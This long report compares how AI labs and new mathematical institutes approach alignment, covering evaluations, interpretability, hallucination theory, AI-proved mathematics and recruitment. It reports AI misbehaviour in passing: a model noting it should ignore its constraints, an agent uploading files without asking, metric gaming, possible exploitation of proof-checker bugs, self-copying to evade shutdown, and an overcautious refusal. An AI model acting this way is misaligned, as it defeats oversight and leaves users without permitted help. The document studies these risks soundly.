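Evaluations can also miss failures that take time to develop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a few employees tried a model trained for long tasks, and it failed in ways the company's evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. The model's persistence was part of the cause, because a model that keeps trying has more chances to do something unwanted. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, a ten-step task goes wrong about 1 per cent of the time and a thousand-step task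 about 63 per cent.

Other failures appear only after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which a reasoning model looks for these failures in how users respond. In September 2026, OpenAI also began to publish individual cases under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that one unreleased model wrote itself notes to ignore its normal constraints, and that another agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, in order to get a citation.

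In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that learning from failures can work if developers use them to find the underlying problem. If they only patch each failure as it appears, he writes, they are "sitting on a time bomb". Resolution's founders raise the same concern when they call the labs' methods reactive.

OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

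Shah and colleagues describe four arguments that developers could make in a safety case. The simplest is that the model is too weak to cause severe harm, but they expect this argument to stop applying soon. Developers could also argue that they would catch harmful actions in time, or that training gave the model the right goals. The most ambitious argument is that developers understand the finished model well enough to certify its outputs without trying every input. This comes closest to what ARC and the new institutes want, and Shah and colleagues say the field is far from it.

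### Safeguards against misuse

Google DeepMind first tests whether a model can help someone cause severe harm, and adds safeguards if it can. Developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, restrict dangerous abilities to vetted users and protect the model's weights from theft. Testers then try to get round the safeguards to find where they need strengthening.

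Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for jailbreaks that defeat its filters. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with bounties on its biological weapons filters. The comparison is useful to the people who maintain the filters, but it does not show how many jailbreaks both the system and the participants missed. Questions of this kind lead RESI's founders to prefer proofs.

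### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model. Many had given up on explaining models neuron by neuron, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, looked instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron activates for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

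*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a companion article, tested practical uses of neurons. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The study also examined "unlearning", which is meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, so a developer who relied on them could be badly mistaken about what knowledge remains in the model.

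Two leading labs have moved their interpretability teams towards practical problems like these. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. Neel Nanda, a researcher on the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team now chooses tasks on which it can test its ideas with today's models. Anthropic's team had aimed to fully understand how neural networks work, but a year after DeepMind's announcement, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

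One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that only read what a model writes may miss more as a result. Anthropic also needs interpretability to investigate incidents, since it is often important to know what a model was "thinking" when it broke a rule.

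### Whether good behaviour generalises

Irving traces his disagreement with the labs to blackboard discussions at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the original debate paper and is now Anthropic's chief executive. As Irving remembers it, Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and then scaled it up, the good behaviour would generalise. Irving expected a break between human-level and superhuman systems. All the data would come from before the break, so they could not show how a model would behave after it.

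Irving's example is Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. Its developers had trained it mainly to answer factual questions and to avoid racist statements, and it did both fairly well. After they trained it on some poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving's interviewer objected that models were much weaker then, and that a more capable one would surely apply the rule to poems too. Irving replied that Claude Fable had recently mistaken his question about a rental contract for a possible cyberattack. Together, the examples show that models can apply a rule too narrowly or too broadly, but neither involves a superhuman model, so they support Irving's caution more than his prediction of a break.

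In the labs' own documents, researchers express less optimism than Irving ascribes to Amodei. Shah and colleagues write that a model may behave badly in situations it did not meet in training, even if its supervision was good. They also say it is unclear how developers could show that training had covered enough of the situations a model will face. They rely on gradual progress, repeated testing and the second line of defence. Lindsey hopes that interpretability will help Anthropic predict how training shapes a model's alignment, and such predictions would be unnecessary if good behaviour reliably generalised.

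The disagreement is therefore about whether gradual progress in ability gives developers enough warning of alignment problems. A model could improve in small steps and still pass the point where people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose each generation of models has a 99 per cent chance of passing its good behaviour on to the next. The chance that the behaviour survives ten generations is about 90 per cent. If the chance per generation is 95 per cent, it falls to about 60 per cent. Tests between generations would improve these odds, but only while they still worked on the stronger models. Shah and colleagues expect to repair their methods as they go, while Irving thinks the kind of evidence available could change just when developers most need it.

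Irving also rejects an argument he heard attributed to Rohin Shah, the lead author of DeepMind's plan. The argument is that developers will mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or at most a month, so the models will not learn to take over the world, which would take much longer. Irving answers that a plan lasting years can consist of week-long tasks, including writing the plan.

### The two agendas compared

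| | Lab safety teams | Mathematical institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Object of study | Present models and the next few generations | Any system that satisfies stated assumptions, including a superintelligence |
| Evidence accepted | Test results, monitoring data and incidents | Proofs and theories, along with experiments |
| Time horizon | Use now or within about 18 months, with some longer projects | Use before superintelligence arrives |
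| Need for frontier models | High for monitoring and evaluations, lower for some interpretability | Low for the theory itself, high for research automation |
| Who uses the result | Mainly the lab's own staff | Labs, if they choose to adopt it |

When OpenAI had trouble with its long-running model, it needed to know which new tests would have caught the failures. It had the model, the records and the authority to pause access. A theorist could instead ask whether any set of short tests can rule out failures that develop only over long tasks. An answer would apply to later models too, but it would not have helped OpenAI decide what to do that week.

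Resolution's founders think superintelligence may be only a few years away, so they have little more time than the labs do. But they are preparing for a more capable system, which they cannot yet run experiments on.

Not all lab research needs a frontier model. Shone and Dunlap worked with models that anyone can download, and the neuron with the two meanings of "John" is in a model with eight billion parameters. An outside group could have done the same work, but it could not have monitored OpenAI's internal agents without OpenAI's permission.

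### Whether lab research has narrowed

Resolution's founders believe that most safety research at the labs has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. Counts of published papers can partly test this claim. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) identifies 80 relevant papers published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024, and groups them into nine approaches. The labs had published nothing on two other approaches that academics and nonprofits were exploring.

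A forum post about the study, *IAPS: Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, names three areas that might progress slowly without outside support: multi-agent safety, safety by design, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately misalign in order to study them. The companies do some work on model organisms themselves. Shah and colleagues include them in DeepMind's plan, and Shone and Dunlap used several to test whether neurons could reveal hidden behaviour. RESI has made safety by design its main purpose.

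The count is rough. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said in a comment on Stein-Perlman's (2024) post that the data missed about half of the company's interpretability output. A count of papers also does not measure their quality or include work that the labs keep private.

Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, a much larger collection than Delaney and Guest's. They focused mainly on what happens once people use AI systems, and noted that Delaney and Guest had covered only pre-release safety research. The earlier count therefore probably understates the labs' work on monitoring.

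More recent lists also show a variety of topics. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* names seven safety teams at Google DeepMind, whose subjects include amplified oversight, interpretability, loss of control and the causes of agents' incentives. Irving himself says the labs have chosen quite different technical approaches to character training and safeguards.

But several topics can depend on one assumption. Suppose character training, scalable oversight and monitoring each have a 10 per cent chance of failing on a superintelligence. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. If they have a common cause, such as AI supervisors that become unreliable beyond human level, that chance could be as high as one in ten. Resolution's criticism is stronger if "bets" means separate reasons to expect success than if it means separate teams.

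The changes in interpretability support the charge too. Teams at two competing labs gave up much of their long-term work for problems they could test soon, as the pull towards urgent work that Resolution's founders describe would suggest. They had good reasons, because models were already misbehaving and monitors might miss further misbehaviour. But less research now goes into the full understanding of models that the strongest kind of safety case would need. Interpretability is still far larger than ARC's programme. *Reverse engineering*, a page of the same review, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers across the field are trying to reverse-engineer models, compared with ARC's one to ten.

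The labs' agendas are mostly experimental. Shah and colleagues prioritise areas that already have experimental support, though they call agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods worthwhile longer-term investments. Some lab researchers also do theoretical work. Jonah Brown-Cohen, first author of the paper on prover-estimator debate, is a core contributor to DeepMind's plan, and OpenAI researchers have proved a theorem about a familiar fault of language models.

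### Why language models hallucinate

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking a leading open model three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. They told it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang were then at OpenAI, and the fourth author, Santosh Vempala, was at Georgia Tech. Kalai later co-founded RESI.

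Their theorem concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training. It compares two tasks. One is to generate a statement, and the other is to decide whether a given statement is valid. For the second task, half of the statements come from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can do this task if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is:

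generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between how often the model produces statements it would accept and how often those statements occur in the training text.

The proof has two cases, one for each way the classifier can go wrong. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, which adds directly to the generation error. If it rejects valid statements that are common in the training text, the model has given them too little probability. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the missing probability must go elsewhere. Valid statements below the threshold can hold at most |V|/|E| of it, and poor calibration can account for δ, so the rest must go to errors.

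For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers: the right date and "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answer to 70 per cent of the questions and has no information about the rest, so it guesses every date with equal probability. Each of those dates has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It correctly rejects the random errors but also rejects the true dates, so it is wrong half the time on these questions and 15 per cent of the time overall. The model is calibrated, so δ is zero. By the theorem, its generation error is at least 2 × 15 per cent minus 2/364, or about 29.5 per cent. The actual error is 29.9 per cent.

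The same model could avoid every error by answering "I don't know" whenever it lacked the information. The training text in this example always gives a date, so these answers would raise δ to 30 per cent, and the theorem would no longer require any errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination follows from training a base model to match the statistics of text, which favours a low δ, and is not inevitable for language models in general.

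They also use the facts that a model saw only once to estimate how much it is missing. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not include questions or the option of saying "I don't know". The new version corrects for limited data. For a calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18 per cent with a hundred million training examples, but below 8 per cent with one million.

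The proof does not depend on next-word prediction or on the design of today's networks, so it would also cover a future base model trained to match text. This makes it more like the institutes' work than the labs' usual research. The proof does not cover the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. For that stage, Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will score higher than one that admits ignorance.

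Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a mistake. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. If it guessed when 80 per cent sure, it would lose an average of 1 point per question. OpenAI could use this rule in its own tests, but Kalai and colleagues want it in the benchmarks that the whole industry uses to rank models, so they have to persuade the people who run those benchmarks.

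## Whether theory can keep pace with AI development

Theoretical work on alignment has usually been slow. Irving and his co-authors proposed debate in 2018, and in July 2026 researchers were still correcting the proof for a version meant to resist obfuscated arguments. If superintelligence is only a few years away, research at that speed will probably come too late. The new institutes hope to go much faster by using AI, and the argument for this runs roughly as follows:

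1. Superintelligence may arrive within a few years.
2. AI can now do research mathematics.
3. Proofs and theories, combined with experiments, screen out false progress better than experiments alone.
4. An institute that automates theory can therefore catch up with the labs.

The conclusion also requires that somebody chooses the right theorems to prove and that AI speeds up theory more than it speeds up the labs' own work, but this list includes neither condition.

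### Superintelligence within a few years

Resolution's founders say only that superintelligence may arrive soon, which nobody can check in advance. But forecasters were recently much too cautious about AI in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035. Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including making better AI.

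Short timelines make the institutes' work more urgent but also less likely to succeed. If superintelligence arrives in 18 months, even automated theory may be too late, while if it takes 30 years, university departments may be able to do the work without much automation. The case for a large, fast institute is strongest somewhere in between. Irving would prefer more time, and when 80,000 Hours asked him when AI development should slow down, he said "Now". He guessed that fewer than ten people could bring this about by agreeing to it.

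### Recent results in mathematics

In May 2026 an AI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, a little under two per point. A large grid with a spacing of one fifth has about six per point, because most points have 12 neighbours one unit away. Four of these are five steps along one axis, and the other eight are three steps along one axis and four along the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than refined grids of this kind. More precisely, for every ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The refutation means that for some fixed ε above zero, arbitrarily large sets of points exceed this limit.

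In October, AI overturned a belief on which computer scientists had built a good deal of theory. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. A well-known method takes about n² steps, and most experts thought no method could reduce the exponent. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, reproduces a note from two years earlier in which its author shared this belief. According to the note, between 15 and 20 other problems are equivalent to 3SUM, so either all of them have a faster method or none does.

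In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) reduced the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992, and the exponent for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves only about 1 per cent of the steps, before counting any overheads. The result matters because many other conclusions relied on the belief that these exponents could not be reduced.

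Three weeks later, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved too. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, and the hypothesis was that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model discovered the method, and there is also a Lean version of the proof.

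These refutations are encouraging for the institutes but also awkward. RESI wants guarantees that rest on explicit mathematical assumptions, like those in cryptography. Cryptography relies mostly on assumptions other than these two, but a guarantee about a superintelligence has to rest on assumptions that the superintelligence cannot refute.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It implies that the number of primes up to x differs from a certain smooth estimate by little more than √x. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the communities of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

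People can verify the proof much better than they can understand it. Rubinstein records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a group at Anthropic used Claude to shorten it to about 76,000 lines within five days. His own readable account runs to 265 pages and still depends on 13 statements it does not prove. This lack of understanding hardly matters for the Riemann hypothesis, whose meaning is already clear, but developers need to understand why a safety theorem holds in order to judge whether it will still roughly hold when a real system breaks some of its assumptions.

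AI can also produce mathematics in bulk. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 articles on 6 October, each with a new result that its models had worked on for an average of three hours. The premise that AI can do research mathematics therefore holds. But people had stated the Erdős, 3SUM, 3-SAT and Riemann problems precisely long before AI worked on them, and alignment has few such problems.

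### Research judgement

Resolution's founders wrote in June 2026 that models lacked the tacit knowledge of the best human researchers, who learn through long experience which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this knowledge, which researchers often call taste, in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended tasks typical of research at frontier labs. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs the experiments, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. Each attempt stops after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

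Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. A model that matches the expert's score with half the computing counts as twice as good. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as good as the standard, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. This figure of 2.3 is uncertain because there were so few tasks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. By this measure, the leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores on the tasks have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

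Part of what Resolution's founders wrote is now out of date, because TasteVal shows that at least one model designs experiments more efficiently than the experts Jaffe and Sherburn recruited. However, TasteVal does not test whether a model would choose a worthwhile problem itself, because each task supplies the problem.

Models do less well when they have to make that choice. In August 2026 Anthropic published TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. For each pair, the model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers, so even experts often disagree about which proposal is better. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar gap in political science. The newest models designed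 better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

The 3SUM result shows how much a human idea can matter. Vassilevska Williams gave two publicly available Claude models her 2023 notes on an approach that she and a doctoral student had sketched and then abandoned. In a single run each, both models used the approach to refute a related set of conjectures within half an hour, and they soon reached the 3SUM result from there. Without the notes, neither model refuted the related conjectures in three attempts. However, Anthropic's internal model had found the same approach without her notes, so models may not need such hints for long.

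For now, Resolution plans to rely on people's judgement and use AI to multiply it. Its founders compare this to giving a successful professor a larger laboratory. They also want to record their experts' choices so that models can learn from them.

### Proofs as filters

An AI agent working on alignment can improve a metric without making real progress. For example, an agent asked to lower a model's rate of false answers may find that the rate falls fastest if the model refuses most questions. Resolution believes theoretical research has an advantage over such "metric climbing" because it offers more ways to check a result against the truth. Its founders write that even a "pseudo-proof" is worth hundreds of experiments.

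Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 results, of which 50 are sound, and a filter passes 90 per cent of the sound results and 10 per cent of the unsound ones. The table shows the effect of adding a second filter of the same quality.

| | Sound results left | Unsound results left | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One filter | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two independent filters | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
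| Two filters with the same blind spots | 45 | 95 | 32% |

A researcher who builds on a result will be right about one time in three after one filter, and four times in five after two independent filters. If the second filter makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it adds nothing. If their mistakes partly overlap, so that the second filter always passes half of the 95 unsound results and treats the others independently, only about 44 per cent of the results that pass both are sound.

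Combining theory and experiment is promising because they tend to fail for different reasons, since an experiment can mislead if the test conditions are unusual and a proof if its assumptions are false. Resolution's founders also plan to have models check their work against a model from another family, which should remove some shared errors.

A formal proof is a much better filter than the one in the table, because it is checked down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. If a checker passed only one unsound result in 10,000, more than 99 per cent of the results that got through would be sound. Formal checking also makes it easier to divide up the work. As Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains, people can break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately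 and combine the results, confident that each piece is correct.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that after AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, people soon found several in Lean's core and in other proof checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has not seen one try this without being told to. Lean's developers already advised people to run several checkers by different programmers, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further and wrote a checker with a proof of its reliability. Volunteers used that checker, Lean's own and several others for the Riemann hypothesis.

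They also had to confirm that the code compiled, that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, and that this statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Computers did almost all of this, but number theorists had to vet the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which sets out these tests, warns that AI-written Lean code means little until someone has run them. About 45 per cent of OpenAI's 722 papers included some Lean code, and nobody had yet tested all of it systematically. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

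The premise about filters is therefore well supported for checking whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but less so for checking whether the theorem applies to a real AI system, which no proof checker can determine.

### Errors that people do not catch

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Irving co-wrote, makes a detailed case against relying on automated research. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents works out how to align the next. The agents' research leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents themselves are not scheming, the assessment could be badly wrong and still look convincing.

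Their argument depends on a distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have a clear standard of success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as saying whether a picture shows a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement of them is systematically flawed. For example, researchers may have to decide how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model tells them about a superintelligence. Alignment research is full of such questions because nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see what it does.

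Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to find than errors in human research. One reason is that training rewards work that people approve of. If an agent makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers can recognise 80 of them, training may remove those 80 and leave the other 20. The agent's work is then better, but reviewers no longer find any mistakes and may conclude that there are none. AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test. As agents become more capable, they may also produce more research than people can read, and arguments that people cannot follow.

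Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a model is safe, but all ten rely on one theory of how models form personas. If that theory is false, the evidence from all ten fails. Using AI agents to do the research makes this more likely, because many of them share the same weights and training data. Nobody may know which blind spots the papers share.

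In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists gave up the idea that light travels through a medium called the aether after experiments failed to detect it. In alignment, researchers might not discover an error until a misaligned superintelligence is released.

The evidence so far fits this division between crisp and fuzzy tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI agents succeeded on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The study compared the agents with 28 people who each had at least a year of technical AI safety experience. It cautions that the result may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that researchers at frontier labs might have done better than these participants.

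Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is to train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. The other is scalable oversight, which could break a fuzzy question into easier parts, but existing methods do not combine correlated evidence properly. So Resolution may need some of the methods it wants to develop before it can safely automate their development.

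The objection applies less to an institute that proves theorems than to a lab that relies on thousands of experiments, because a proof is a clear-cut result and one theorem can replace many correlated studies. But it applies fully to the work of applying a theorem to a trained neural network, where the institutes' guarantees are already weakest.

### Choosing definitions

Resolution's founders suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, which is also the part that Lean cannot check. Suppose a researcher defines an agent as safe if it always stops when someone presses a button. An agent could satisfy this definition by starting a copy of itself on another computer before it stops. If the researcher also forbids copying, the agent could persuade a person to carry on its work.

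AI can help with this. RESI intends to use AI agents to stress-test definitions, which could mean asking them to design systems that meet a definition and still cause harm. RESI's founders also expect definitions and mechanisms to develop together, so a new protocol may reveal the right concept. An agent could probably find both loopholes in the shutdown example within minutes. But someone still has to recognise each one as a loophole, which is harder when the harm is subtle or people disagree about whether it is a harm. A long search that finds no loophole is still only a test, so it has the limits that RESI's founders see in other tests.

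### Whether the labs speed up as well

Labs can use AI for research too. Suppose a useful theory of alignment would take human researchers 30 years and superintelligence would take them six. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the theory takes three years and superintelligence takes about seven months. In this example, the theory comes first only if AI speeds up work on it more than five times as much as it speeds up work on superintelligence.

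Theory might gain more from AI agents than AI development does. Labs still have to test ideas on scarce chips, and a large training run takes a long time however clever its designers are. A proof needs only the computing power used to run the agents. Theorists can also use Lean to check proofs quickly and reliably, and most sciences have no comparable check.

Other considerations favour the labs. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, it is usually easy to measure whether a model has become more capable, so developers can repeatedly train it, test it and adjust the training. Labs also have the strongest models first. Anthropic, for example, used unreleased models to refute the 3SUM and Exponential Time hypotheses. The labs can also spend far more on computing than any institute. TasteVal's tasks represent the labs' own research, so its results are direct evidence that the labs will speed up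 but only indirect evidence about theorists.

Resolution's founders do not claim that theory will keep pace with AI development. They argue that if AI can eventually do everything people can, it can by definition do alignment research, but it might become misaligned first. They are not confident that automating this research will work in time, even if the AI systems involved are not scheming.

On whether its approach is fast enough, RESI says, "It has to be, and there is reason for optimism." The first half of that answer states a need but offers no evidence. The optimism rests partly on cryptography, where ideas have sometimes followed one another quickly. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, and a practical scheme followed within about a year. But the public did not use such encryption widely until the web browsers of the 1990s. Ideas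 for AI safety might spread faster because a few companies train all the leading models, but only if those companies want to adopt them.

RESI's founders also say that progress does not depend on a single breakthrough, because definitions, impossibility results and mechanisms can improve current systems along the way. This answer is better because it does not require a complete theory before superintelligence arrives. For example, developers can already use the scoring rule that Kalai and his co-authors proposed alongside the theorem about hallucination, even though the theorem is far from a theory of safe superintelligence.

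## How the institutes recruit mathematicians

AI agents can prove theorems, but the institutes still need people to decide which theorems are worth proving. Few people have done research in both mathematics and AI safety. The institutes can compete for those few or bring in mathematicians from other fields. They differ in how much they are prepared to teach the newcomers.

### Whom each institute wants

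Resolution wants experienced researchers at a range of levels but does not plan to hire anyone who needs substantial mentorship. Its founders admit that this may reduce opportunities for people early in their careers. If a professor with three doctoral students moves to Resolution, the students lose their supervisor and Resolution has no place for them. The founders would regret this, because they expect new ideas to become more valuable as AI automates other parts of research, and because healthy sciences have usually relied on contact between generations to produce such ideas. They asked how the field could help, perhaps with something like postdoctoral positions for younger researchers with their own agendas, but did not offer any such positions themselves.

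Resolution also has a financial reason to prefer people who can start at once. When it announced its $160 million grant, it said that $52 million of it depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs.

MAISI also wants senior people, since its semester is for faculty members, but it expects them to know little about AI safety and plans to teach them the existing theory. RESI seems to expect some junior researchers, since it has promised to help them get credit for their ideas.

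Someone who has just finished a doctorate in number theory therefore has few ways to join the institutes directly. Resolution would probably consider them too inexperienced, and they do not have the faculty post that MAISI's semester requires. They are more likely to start with a course or fellowship at another organisation.

### Courses, residencies and fellowships

Some programmes aim only to introduce the subject. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran one, *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, for six weeks in November and December 2025. Its organisers wrote that many mathematicians want to contribute but lack a clear entry point. They held talks and question sessions with people already in the field. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, spoke about how neural networks work. Shafi Goldwasser lectured on using interactive proofs to check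 the outputs of language models.

Within a year, Goldwasser had co-founded RESI, and Daniel Murfet, one of the Sydney organisers, had co-founded Resolution. Both were already working on the subject before the focus period, so they are not evidence that it turned newcomers into safety researchers. The period may have helped the founders of different institutes learn about each other's work.

PIBBSS and Iliad's *Research Residency 2026* was a full-time, six-week programme in London, from 5 January to 13 February. PIBBSS brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, and Iliad organises courses and conferences on the mathematics of alignment. The organisers mainly wanted people with a doctorate or postdoctoral experience in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. Residents received a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. Each had a mentor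 and could choose from a long list of topics, including debate and heuristic arguments.

Residents were meant to produce a research proposal. Iliad would then help them apply to funders for another 6 to 24 months of support, either to start new research groups or to join other projects. This could ease the shortage of people to lead new organisations. Whether residents find funding is also a clear test of the residency's success.

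MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley, lasts ten weeks and has a theory track. The latest programme was due to finish on 4 December, with an extension for some fellows. Fellows must produce something concrete, such as a paper, a technical report or a formal result, though MATS expects many to keep refining their work afterwards. One group of fellows works in ARC's offices. Each meets a mentor for at least an hour a week and typically spends about a quarter of their time collaborating with other people or learning about other people's research. Another group studies how AI systems can prove that their outputs are correct, which is close to the work of RESI's founders.

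Ten weeks is a short time for mathematical research, where a single problem can take years. The Fields Institute's Centre for Mathematical AI advertises two-year postdoctoral fellowships in Toronto on the mathematical foundations of interpretability, paying 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. The posts depend on the programme getting funding. Applicants need a doctorate in mathematics, statistics, physics, computer science or neuroscience. PrincInt, a partner in the programme, promises fellows mentorship from both mathematicians and AI safety researchers. After two years of safety research, a fellow would be a more plausible candidate for Resolution than someone straight from a doctorate.

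There is little public evidence about what participants in these programmes do next. The most useful figure would be how many are still working on safety two years later, but most of the programmes are too recent for anyone to know it.

### Levine's open problems

A mathematician can also start alone, by choosing a problem. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) sets out eight open problems for mathematicians with no experience of AI safety, arranged so that readers can turn straight to their own field. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, distinguishes "artisanal" mathematicians, who do mathematics by and for people, from "industrial" ones, who work with AI. He wants to recruit both to a "civic" approach, in which they choose problems for the good they might do. In 2024 he gave a talk in Cambridge, England, also called *Math for AI Safety*, on what mathematicians could contribute.

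Levine's first problem continues MIRI's work on how a program can cooperate with a program whose code differs from its own in the prisoner's dilemma. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate itself.

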